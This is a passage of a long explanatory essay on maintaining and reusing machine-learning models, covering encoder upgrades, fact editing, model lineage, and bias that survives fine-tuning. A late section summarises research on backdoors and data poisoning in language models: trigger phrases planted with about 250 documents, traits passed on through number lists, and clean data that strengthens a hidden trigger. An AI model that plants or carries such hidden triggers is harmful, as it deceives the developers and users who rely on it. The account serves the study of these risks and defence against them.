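In conventional software, programmers decide in advance what each part of a program should do, and a defect is any deviation from that. Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius (2019) point out in *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* that a deep learning system has training data in place of a specification, so there is "no simple definition of a bug". They mean data that pair each input with a correct output, which an unsupervised encoder doesn't have. No list of 500 numbers is the correct one for a given patient,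 so engineers can call Deep Patient's encoder faulty only in relation to some task.

### Entanglement

Training sets all of a model's weights together, so a change in one input can change the best weights for all the others. Changes to the training data or learning settings can have the same effect. The best-known account of this problem is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), in which Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google. They summed the problem up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and called it entanglement.

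Suppose a delivery company's model predicts arrival times by adding loading time to a driving time that another team's model estimates. The driving estimates are always five minutes too low, so the arrival model has learned from past deliveries to add five minutes. If the other team corrects its estimates, every predicted arrival will be five minutes too late. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one model can damage another that has adapted to its errors.

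Entanglement is a separate problem from opacity, since both models in this example could be readable, but opacity makes it harder to deal with. An engineer who saw an unexplained "+5" in the arrival model might guess the reason. Nobody would recognize the same compensation in a classifier built on 500 unnamed numbers, where it could be spread over hundreds of weights.

Sculley and colleagues also describe "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge, for instance by reading it from a log file. General-purpose embeddings seem especially likely to have such consumers. A model's owner can't test a change on systems they don't know about.

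Traditional code can also be hard to maintain. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Still, the problems they described have lasted. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini, 2025) reviews 124 papers and lists 41 challenges in maintaining machine-learning systems, including 13 that affect one another across stages of the work.

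### Replacing an encoder

Many search engines store an embedding of every document in an index. When a query arrives, an encoder embeds it too, and the engine returns the documents whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the query's. Suppose an index holds three articles, with the embeddings (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for cars and (−1, 0) for taxes. The query "kitten" has the embedding (0.9, 0.1).

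A new encoder could represent everything equally well but with every vector rotated by 90 degrees, because training does not determine the orientation. It would turn "kitten" into (−0.1, 0.9) and the cat article into (0, 1).

| Article | Old query, old index | New query, new index | New query, old index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Cars | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Taxes | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

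Each encoder works well with its own index. If an engineer installs the new encoder but keeps the old index, a search for "kitten" returns the article about cars first and the one about cats last. The program still runs without an error message because the index contains lists of the right length.

Real encoders can be just as incompatible. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 8,192 texts at a time and checked how often one model's embedding of a text was closest to another model's embedding of the same text. The rate was 0% for models that started from different pretrained networks, but 99% to 100% for models that all started from the network BERT, even though different teams had trained them further. A shared starting point can therefore preserve much of the geometry.

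Supervised encoders have the same problem when people use their internal representations. But a supervised classifier also outputs named labels, such as "cat". Unlike embeddings, these labels keep their meaning after an upgrade, so other programs can continue to rely on them.

### Recomputing the index, or avoiding it

The most reliable remedy is to embed every document again. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) gives rough and inconsistent estimates of the graphics processor (GPU) time this takes. For a million documents, one table lists about 100 hours and another lists half an hour to an hour. For a billion documents, the estimate is three to six GPU-weeks, and a large company can afford any of these amounts.

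When engineers update an embedding model, they also have to retrain downstream models on the new embeddings, which may take more work than the update itself. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that this retraining often extends a migration to months or even quarters.

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, tried to avoid recomputing by training the new encoder to fit the old index. Their old face-recognition model consisted of an encoder and a classifier that named the person. They froze the old classifier and trained the new encoder on

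loss = L(new classifier, new encoder) + λ L(old classifier, new encoder)

The left-hand term rewards the new encoder for working with its own classifier. The right-hand term rewards it for producing embeddings that the old classifier can also use, which keeps them close to the old embeddings of the same people. The constant λ sets the weight of the right-hand term.

The table shows how often a search found the right person, with false alarms held at 1%.

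| Query encoder | Index | Correct searches |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, ordinary training | Old | 0.0% |
| New, compatible training | Old | 67.2–70.7% |
| New, compatible training | Recomputed | 73.6–74.4% |
| New, ordinary training | Recomputed | 76.9% |

Compatible training delivered 45% to 65% of the improvement without recomputing anything. But it made the new encoder two to three points worse than it could have been, which later researchers considered a serious drawback. *Darwinian Model Upgrades* (2022) also found a significant loss of accuracy when both the query and the index used the compatible encoder. Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues proposed storing extra information about each item from the start to make a later conversion easier, in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (2021).

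The method was also sensitive to training details. When Shen and colleagues trained the new model with a different type of loss from the old one, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 45.5%, which was worse than not upgrading at all. More basically, the method requires both models to have been trained to classify labeled examples. An encoder like SimCLR has no old classifier to freeze, so this method doesn't apply to it.

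### Adapters

An adapter is a small function that converts new query embeddings into the old format, and fitting one requires no labels. Vejendla embedded 20,000 documents with both encoders and fitted a function g that minimizes the average of

‖g(new embedding) − old embedding‖²

The simplest g is a rotation. In the kitten example, it would turn (−0.1, 0.9) back into (0.9, 0.1), and the search would work again. In Vejendla's experiments, adapters recovered 95% to 99% of the results that a fully recomputed index would return.

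An adapter is trained to reproduce the old embedding. If it did so perfectly, every search would return exactly what the old encoder returned, and the upgrade would achieve nothing. Vejendla doesn't report how well the old encoder would have scored on its own.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared adapters with the old encoder in *When the Bill Falls*. They measured Recall@10, the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the top ten results. In a typical upgrade, recall rose from 0.834 with the old encoder to 0.881 with the new one, so an adapter would need 94.7% of the new encoder's recall to match the old one. The best of five types of adapter reached 64% of the new encoder's recall. Across 15 pairs of encoders, adapters beat the old encoder for only one pair, which was two sizes of the same model, and the gain in recall was at most 0.0044.

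The two studies' results probably differ so much partly because Vejendla counted the new encoder's own top results as the correct answers, while Zhao and colleagues used relevance judgments. Vejendla's baseline is also odd, because searching the old index with unconverted queries still returned 59% to 72% of the correct results, whereas Shen and colleagues and Jha and colleagues found almost none.

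Adapters can still keep downstream models running when the goal is to preserve the old behavior. The job-matching system, for example, uses a linear map to convert each new version of its embeddings back to the previous format, and its developers measured no loss in live tests.

For search, Zhao and colleagues recommend a gradual migration. The old index nominates 25 or 50 candidates for each query, and the new encoder embeds and ranks only those. Every document that it embeds goes into the new index, so each has to be processed only once. If each of m queries brings up K out of N documents, the expected share of documents processed is at most

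1 − (1 − K/N)ᵐ

For 6,980 queries with 50 candidates each and a million documents, this is 29%. The actual share was 25% to 27%, because popular documents came up repeatedly. After these queries, the search's recall in the typical upgrade above was within 0.0023 of the new encoder's. With 8.8 million documents, the same queries touched less than 4% of them.

Some users wait a little longer, since embedding 50 candidates took between 31 and 187 milliseconds. The saving is also temporary, because whichever method engineers choose, they must eventually embed every document to retire the old index.

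### Translation without matching examples

Adapters need documents that both encoders have embedded. *ERA* (2026) notes that people who migrate a search engine can simply embed a set of reference texts with both models. Jha and colleagues asked whether embeddings can be translated without any such pairs, using only embeddings from an unknown encoder and embeddings of different texts from a known one.

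Vec2vec trains networks that convert both kinds of embedding into a shared format and back out again. One part of the training rewards translations that a second network can't tell apart from real embeddings. Another requires an embedding translated to the other format and back to end up where it started. A third preserves the dot products between the texts' embeddings, so that similar texts remain similar. When the researchers removed any one of these three parts, almost no translation matched the right text.

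Between text encoders that started from different networks, vec2vec raised the share of correct matches from 0% to between 82% and 100%. It was trained on Wikipedia text and did almost as well on tweets, but got only 1% to 60% correct on medical records. For translations to and from the image-text model CLIP, the results ranged from near 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best attempt.

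These results are good evidence that different encoders arrange ordinary text in similar ways, which supports the view that much of their geometry is not arbitrary. For maintenance, vec2vec is rarely the best option, because anyone who still has the documents can embed them again. It is more useful to someone who has only the embeddings, such as an attacker who has stolen them.

### Editing a stored fact

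Engineers might try to change one thing a model has learned instead of replacing the whole model. The best-studied case is changing a fact in a language model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that first searches for where the model stores the fact.

Researchers gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" unlikely. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the recorded activity at a single point in the network. Where this made "Seattle" likely again, the restored activity evidently carried the information. The points with the strongest effect included the middle layers at the end of the subject's name.

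To edit the fact, ROME treats a table of weights W in one of those layers as a kind of dictionary. The layer receives a list of numbers k, which identifies the subject, and produces Wk, which contains facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the table to

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

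Here k* is the list for the Space Needle, and C records which lists are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs those lists less. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, the intended output.

The formula also shows where side effects come from. In the simplest case, C has no effect, and the output for any other subject k changes by

(v* − Wk*) × (k · k*) / (k* · k*)

Suppose that k*, the list of numbers representing the Space Needle, is (1, 0). An edit to the Space Needle doesn't affect a subject whose list is (0, 1), but a subject whose list is (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. Under superposition, the lists of different subjects overlap, so an edit to one will usually affect others at least slightly.

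In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether engineers can use the tracing step to choose which layer to edit. They edited facts in many different layers and compared the results with the tracing. When they replaced one fact with another, the tracing results gave essentially no indication of which layer would work best. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing suggested the fact was not stored.

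Knowing where a model stores a fact may not help much with changing it, likely because tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows which activity carries the fact while the model answers. But every layer adds its output to a stream that all the layers share, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what another contributed. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

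Later tests have been less favorable to editing than the early ones. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that edits succeeded only 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The main reason was a flaw in the earlier tests, which gave the model the correct beginning of the answer while it was still answering. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, had already found that models lost earlier edits and general abilities as edits accumulated, slowly at first and then abruptly.

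An edit can also change too little. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that models often failed to update facts that follow from the edited one. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France.

All of these methods require a fact that someone can state, with a wrong answer and a right one. An engineer can't state such a fact for an image encoder that pays too much attention to logos. Kauffmann and colleagues removed CLIP's text channels, which is probably the closest counterpart to these methods but much cruder, because it weakens the response to all text.

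### Where to make the repair

Kauffmann and colleagues favor repairing a flawed encoder over correcting each downstream model, because engineers would otherwise have to repeat the repair for every new application. They also note that a known flaw can persist for a long time in a widely used encoder, because retraining is expensive and new versions come out only at intervals.

However, entanglement makes repairing the encoder more work than it looks, since any change to the encoder can affect all the models that use it. Suppose 40 downstream models share an encoder and a flaw harms ten of them. If each local repair takes two weeks of work, ten take 20 weeks. Repairing the encoder might take only four weeks, but if all 40 models then need a week each of retraining and testing, the total is 44 weeks. If the flaw harms 30 models, local repairs take 60 weeks, so repairing the encoder is the better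 choice.

Some of those 40 models may even get worse. A classifier that had learned to compensate for the flaw will keep compensating after the flaw is gone, like the arrival model with its extra five minutes. Sculley and colleagues use the term "improvement deadlock" for systems in which so many models correct one another that improving any single one makes the whole system worse.

Repairing an encoder also doesn't correct the embeddings that the old version has already computed. If the old encoder confused the faces of a minority group, those faces are still confused in the index, and an adapter that leaves the index in place can't separate them. *FastFill* (2023) instead recomputes the index gradually, in a chosen order. When used to replace a biased model, it eliminated the gap in accuracy for the minority group after recomputing only a small fraction of the index.

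Repairing the encoder therefore makes most sense when the flaw is widespread and the repair leaves the rest of the representation nearly unchanged. It is hard to check that the rest is unchanged when nobody knows what it contains. A hospital that downloaded a public encoder may not have the option of repairing it, because the hospital can't make the developer release a new version.

### What a new version changes

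People who use a model regularly learn when to trust it. A radiologist may discover, for instance, that a system gives too many warnings about older patients, and learn to discount those warnings. After an update, that knowledge may be wrong. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley calls the underlying problem update opacity, which occurs when experts can't explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

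*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) identifies several ways this can happen. Sometimes nobody recorded what changed. Sometimes a record exists, but the user can't get to it in time or can't use it, as when a doctor in an emergency has only a long technical document. Copies of the same system at two hospitals can also come to behave differently if they receive different updates.

Only part of this problem comes from the opacity of neural networks. If a company changed a simple, readable formula without telling anyone, its users would be just as confused, but publishing the change would solve the problem. With a retrained encoder, however, the radiologist couldn't work out which warnings to trust from either a complete list of the altered weights or a statement such as "trained on 20% more data."

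Ferrario and Hatherley propose that developers track several properties of a system, including its accuracy for different groups, and tell users when one of them changes by more than a set amount. They argue that announcing every change would overwhelm people. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", but many smaller changes can also affect how far users should trust an output. Their proposal is sensible, though it can only cover properties that developers thought to measure.

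Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model has changed between versions. If one version gets 90 of 100 cases right and the next gets 92, the new version may have fixed two errors and made no new ones, or it may have fixed ten and made eight. A user who had learned to rely on the model for those eight cases would be worse off.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the text encoders bge-base and e5-base had almost identical recall (0.8805 and 0.8796). Yet on average, 11% of the documents in e5-base's top ten were not among bge-base's top 50. In eleven other upgrades on the same collection, the figure was between 14% and 29%. A company that switched between the two encoders would see almost no change in recall, but its users would get noticeably different results. Most such encoders learn from unlabeled text and then receive some training on matched questions and answers, so either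 stage could be responsible for the differences.

The best-known measurements come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the March version had called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. Neither version was really testing the numbers, so the drop probably didn't reflect a loss of mathematical ability. The first edition of the study had tested only primes, which made the drop look larger.

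The share of GPT-4's programming answers that a computer could run directly also fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. These marks might have helped people reading the answers, but they broke software that ran the answers directly. Like most findings about released chatbots, these changes provide little evidence about unsupervised learning in particular.

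## How flaws pass from a reused model to the systems built on it

A company that updates its own model knows where the old version came from. But many companies build on a model that someone else trained, and their customers may not know whose model it is. A flaw in the original can remain after several rounds of reuse, in a product with a different name.

### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer

In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a language model whose weights anyone can download and modify. In March, the US company Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched the coding model Composer 2 without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that a developer soon found an identifier beginning with "kimi-k2p5" in a response from Cursor's servers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*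 (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot said that the use was authorized.

At each step toward the product, the next user had less information. Moonshot can look up the text it trained the model on. People who download the weights can run any test they like, but the release doesn't have to include the training text, so they often can't trace a behavior to the documents that caused it.

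The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor built the model by continuing the pretraining of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and adding reinforcement learning. According to Cursor's Lee Robinson, the base model accounts for about a quarter of the computing used for the final model. Composer 2's benchmark scores differ from Kimi K2.5's, so Moonshot's test results no longer describe Composer 2. Cursor's tests describe it better, but they don't show which behaviors came from Kimi K2.5.

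Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same version of Kimi and added a form of distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), when the model made a mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a short hint and trained the model to respond as it would have with the hint. Here the same model was both teacher and student. When they are different models, the student receives none of the teacher's weights, and its users depend on the developer to tell them which model was the teacher.

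A programmer who uses the finished product sees only its answers and its name. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that developers can adapt a model, rename it and put it in other products without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the Homeland Security Committee investigated Airbnb and DoorDash as well as Cursor's owner. A renamed American model would be just as hard to trace, although the committees argue against Chinese models in particular.

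Longer chains are fairly common on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads there go to models at least two rounds of modification away from their base. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models. One IBM model's tree spanned five generations and included 146 descendants. The trees are built from the parent models that developers name, so they leave out undisclosed relationships like the one between Kimi and Composer.

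### How developers choose a model

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 engineers who use Hugging Face. The engineers decided whether an existing model would suit the task, then picked a few candidates, trained them further on their own data, compared the results and deployed the best one. Almost all of them treated a model's popularity as a sign of quality. Ten complained that details were missing, for instance about training data, and nine had found that models performed worse than their developers claimed. The researchers had invited the site's most prolific contributors, so less experienced users probably notice fewer of these problems.

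It is sensible for engineers to compare candidate models on their own data, but this can only reveal flaws that affect those data. To learn about other flaws, they depend on the model card, the page where developers describe a model. Jiang and colleagues collected 63,182 models in 2022. The ninth most downloaded, a language model with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no card.

Newer surveys show that documentation is still often missing or incomplete. Laufer and colleagues found model cards for 67% of models. Within family trees of models, a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of the derived models' cards contained wording that marks them as automatically generated. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found training datasets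 listed for 39%, limitations for 17% and safety risks for 10%.

Erfan and colleagues counted only information that their software could extract into standard fields, so the true shares are probably higher. Popular models also seem to be better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) used a keyword search and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, but such a search doesn't measure the sections' quality. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture and test scores, while few treated safety, bias or limitations in depth.

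Better model cards would help with facts that the developer knows, such as the name of the base model. They would help less with opacity, because the makers of an unsupervised encoder can't list a flaw in its representation that they haven't found.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

An engineer might hope that training a reused model further on carefully balanced data would remove its biases. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a simple linear classifier why this can fail. For an input x with the correct answer y (0 or 1), the gradient that training follows is

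(σ(w · x) − y) x

where w is the list of weights and σ turns a score into a probability. Suppose that x has two entries, one for an animal's shape and one for a yellow square in the corner, and that the original training gave them the weights 1 and 3. If none of the new images contains a yellow square, the second entry of x is always 0, and so is the second entry of the gradient. The weight of 3 never changes, however long the engineer trains. The first image with a yellow square will still get 3 points for it.

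Real networks are not linear, so Salman and colleagues tested image classifiers. They pasted a yellow square into some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a network on the result, and adapted it to a range of new tasks whose training images had no squares. They measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified test image caused it to be misclassified. Across all the new tasks, this happened more often than when they adapted a network trained on unaltered ImageNet. The effect was stronger when they retrained only the last layer than when they retrained the whole network.

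In another version, they scattered yellow squares evenly over all classes in the new training data, so the square no longer predicted the class. Retraining the whole network removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. A likely reason is that the frozen layers had mixed the square with features that the new task needed, so retraining the last layer could not remove the square's influence without also losing those features.

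A model's reliance on ordinary features of its training images can also carry over to systems built on it. Researchers trained a network on photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, and then adapted it using photographs without people. It still favored "dog" when a person was in the picture. Another network learned to tell old faces from young ones using mostly older men and younger women. After the researchers retrained it on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age, it still tended to rate men as old.

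The most realistic experiment used the standard ImageNet data, in which a round yellow shape is good evidence for a tennis ball. When the researchers adapted an ImageNet network to CIFAR-10, a small set of images with no tennis balls, pasting a yellow circle into an image still skewed the network's answers. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 didn't have this problem, so the bias must have come from ImageNet.

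All of these source networks learned from labels, so the experiments are not direct evidence about unsupervised encoders. But the linear argument doesn't depend on labels, and retraining only the last layer is the same as training a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, which is how people commonly use SimCLR and similar models. PubMedCLIP may have inherited its reliance on the text printed on chest X-rays from CLIP, the model it is based on, which also relies heavily on text.

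Such biases are probably harder to find in an unsupervised encoder. Salman and colleagues knew to try yellow circles because ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", but researchers have no class names to guide such tests when the data are unlabeled.

### Backdoors in encoders and language models

A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only on a chosen trigger. Suppose an encoder represents cats as (1, 0) and dogs as (0, 1), but represents any picture with a certain small mark as (0, 1). An animal shelter uses the encoder's representations and accurately labeled photographs to train a classifier. None of the shelter's photographs has the mark, so its data cannot reveal the backdoor. The classifier is correct on every test photograph, but it will call a marked cat a dog. Every other classifier that relies on the same representations to separate cats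 from dogs will make the same mistake.

Salman and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues had earlier found that a trigger planted in a supervised network's original training data still strongly affected the adapted model, although the trigger was absent from the new task. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Kurita and colleagues in which altered weights in a pretrained model exposed a backdoor after fine-tuning.

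Attackers can poison a model without access to its weights if they can get documents into its training data. Language models learn from text on the public web, which many people can edit. Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether poisoning a larger language model takes more documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text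 as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

A possible explanation is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning as well, where the clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The vulnerability is therefore not unique to unsupervised learning, but pretraining is more exposed because nobody can read hundreds of billions of words.

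Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and more complex ones may need more documents. A second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. Their result shows that planting a backdoor takes little data, but not how often one would reach a finished product.

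### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can transmit a trait even when the training data seem unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and kept only answers that consisted of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those answers. When asked for its favorite animal, the second copy named that animal more often than it had before fine-tuning. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

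This transfer requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights. That makes sense if the traces in the numbers are side effects of how one particular network stores its preferences. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce the numbers by making a similar internal change, while an unrelated network would need a different change to reproduce them. The condition limits the risk, but developers often fine-tune both models from the same public base model.

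Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a popular and inexpensive way to fine-tune. LoRA leaves each original table of weights W₀ unchanged and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The constant α scales the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a correction of rank 8 has about 66,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full table.

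In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves before fine-tuning. The share rose to 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights directly. It also depended on the standard instruction at the start of every conversation, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." When they fine-tuned the model with that instruction but tested it without it, the share never exceeded 13.1%.

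In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found some transfer without LoRA in another model, Gemma 3, although it faded in most of those runs as training continued. Calling the effect an artifact is therefore a little too strong, but it is clearly fragile. Because it depends on context, a developer who tests a model under one set of instructions could miss a trait that appears under another.

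### Harmless-looking data that become harmful in a mixture

Clarke and colleagues also found that clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student fine-tuned on them answered ordinary questions in English, even when the question mentioned Michael. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. A new student fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when Michael's name appeared, and never otherwise.

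The same thing happened in three experiments that did not involve a teacher with a hidden trait. In one, a model learned 19th-century bird names. In another, a model learned from examples of gaming a test, each with an instruction asking for that behavior. In the third, a small image classifier learned to label handwritten digits that had a white patch as 7.

| Behavior tested | Poisoned examples only, with trigger | Clean examples included, with trigger | Clean examples included, without trigger |
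|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Writing like a 19th-century author | 8.1% | 71.9% | low |
| Harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

Their explanation is that Michael's name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the data don't show which one goes with the teacher's trait. Training favors the smallest sufficient change to the model, and that change links the trait to the task because the task makes up most of the text. The trait therefore doesn't appear in answers to ordinary questions, which don't involve number lists. The clean lists have the same task without the trait, so only Michael's name can account for it.

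A simple statistical model expresses this in a formula. If there are p poisoned and m clean examples, the student shows the following fraction of the trait when it sees the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

Here q is 1 if the clean examples involve the same task and 0 if they are unrelated. The constant a measures how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c measures how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data, rises to 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same task, and stays at 0.03 if the clean examples are unrelated. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match does not test the theory.

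Checking data sets one at a time could miss this backdoor. A filter would find no German in the 5,000 lists, and a model trained on those lists alone would behave normally. The backdoor would appear only after a customer combined the lists with similar data. The experiments used small models, mostly trained with LoRA, and poisoned data that the researchers had designed, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident. Clarke and colleagues suggest it could happen when a developer distills several specialized models into one, if one teacher has an unwanted trait and the others supply the contrast.

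Opacity makes inherited flaws harder to catch, because engineers can't simply search the weights for a link between "Michael" and German, but it doesn't cause the flaws. The problem also affects models trained with labels, like the digit classifier.

### When many systems share a base

Suppose three hospital tools each miss 10% of tumors, and a tumor is caught if at least one tool detects it. If the tools fail independently, all three miss a tumor in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. Now suppose all three use the same encoder, which represents 8% of tumors so badly that no tool built on it can detect them. Each tool still misses 10% overall, but all three miss the same tumor in at least 8% of cases, which is at least 80 times as often. Testing the tools separately would not reveal this correlated failure, and a doctor might take their agreement as confirmation that there is no tumor.

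Many models depend on a few popular ones. Jiang and colleagues give two conflicting counts of the Hugging Face models that used the most popular design, 1,673 and 10,247, both large. These counts show how many systems could share a flaw, but models with the same design may have different weights, and further training may remove a flaw from some of the models built on the original. To measure how correlated their failures are, researchers would have to test many of these models on the same inputs.

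Using different base models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Kömen and colleagues found that all 20 pathology encoders they tested were sensitive to which hospital a slide came from. Models trained on similar data with similar methods can have similar weaknesses even if they share no weights.

The argument for sharing a model is that more people examine it. If each team using an encoder has a 2% chance of noticing a certain flaw, and 200 teams look independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If only one team used the encoder, the flaw would probably go unnoticed. But 200 teams that all run the same standard test are little more likely to find the flaw than one team, and engineers who trust a model because it is popular may not examine it at all. Sharing therefore helps most with flaws that show up in ordinary use, like CLIP's attention to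 logos, and least with a backdoor whose trigger hardly anyone would type.

Repairing the shared model instead of each system built on it saves the most work when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because every customer then gets the repair at once. Copies that customers have already downloaded do not change. If Moonshot corrected a flaw in Kimi K2.5, Cursor would have to repeat its own training on the corrected version or find another way to remove the flaw from its existing model. That training took about three quarters of the computing for Composer 2. Developers also need to know that their model was built on the flawed one. On the day Composer 2 came out, its users would have had no reason to pay attention to a warning about Kimi K2.5.

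## What a model keeps about the people in its training data

A company that builds on someone else's model may receive information about the people whose records, emails or photographs were used to train it. Those people rarely know which models were trained on their data, and the company often doesn't know either. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller argues that this ignorance undermines informed consent and anonymity, two standard protections of privacy.

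### Three levels of opacity

Müller sorts opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Under shallow opacity, the data subject (the person the data are about) doesn't know what a system does, but the institution that runs it could find out. A bank might tell a customer only that "the system" rejected her application. Under standard opacity, the analysts don't know either, which was Joel Dudley's position with Deep Patient. Under deep opacity, nobody can know what the data might reveal when analyzed with a future method or combined with other data.

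A person has to know at least the main implications of agreeing to give informed consent, and an institution is justified in promising anonymity only if it knows that nobody will be able to trace the data back to a person. Müller concludes that neither has this knowledge when the system is opaque, so the consent is not informed and the promise is not justified.

The argument is weakest for shallow opacity, which the bank can end by explaining what it does. For standard opacity, the argument's strength depends on what a person needs to know in order to consent. Patients consent to drugs that work in ways nobody understands, because trials have measured the risks. A patient could likewise consent to the use of her records if someone had measured how often such models leak them, even if nobody could interpret the models. Standard opacity therefore undermines consent only as far as it prevents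 people from measuring the risk.

Deep opacity is a more serious problem, at least for anonymity. Müller points to databases that owners released because they seemed safe, before someone found a clever way to identify the people in them. This kind of opacity has little to do with neural networks, since a spreadsheet of birth dates and nationalities has it too. Müller also goes too far in saying that a data set that provably reveals nothing about any individual "would have to be devoid of information". A survey can show how common a disease is while revealing almost nothing about any one respondent.

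### Memorization in language models

How far this argument applies to a trained model depends on what the model keeps from its training data. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) defines memorization as a model retaining information tied to specific training examples instead of learning patterns that generalize.

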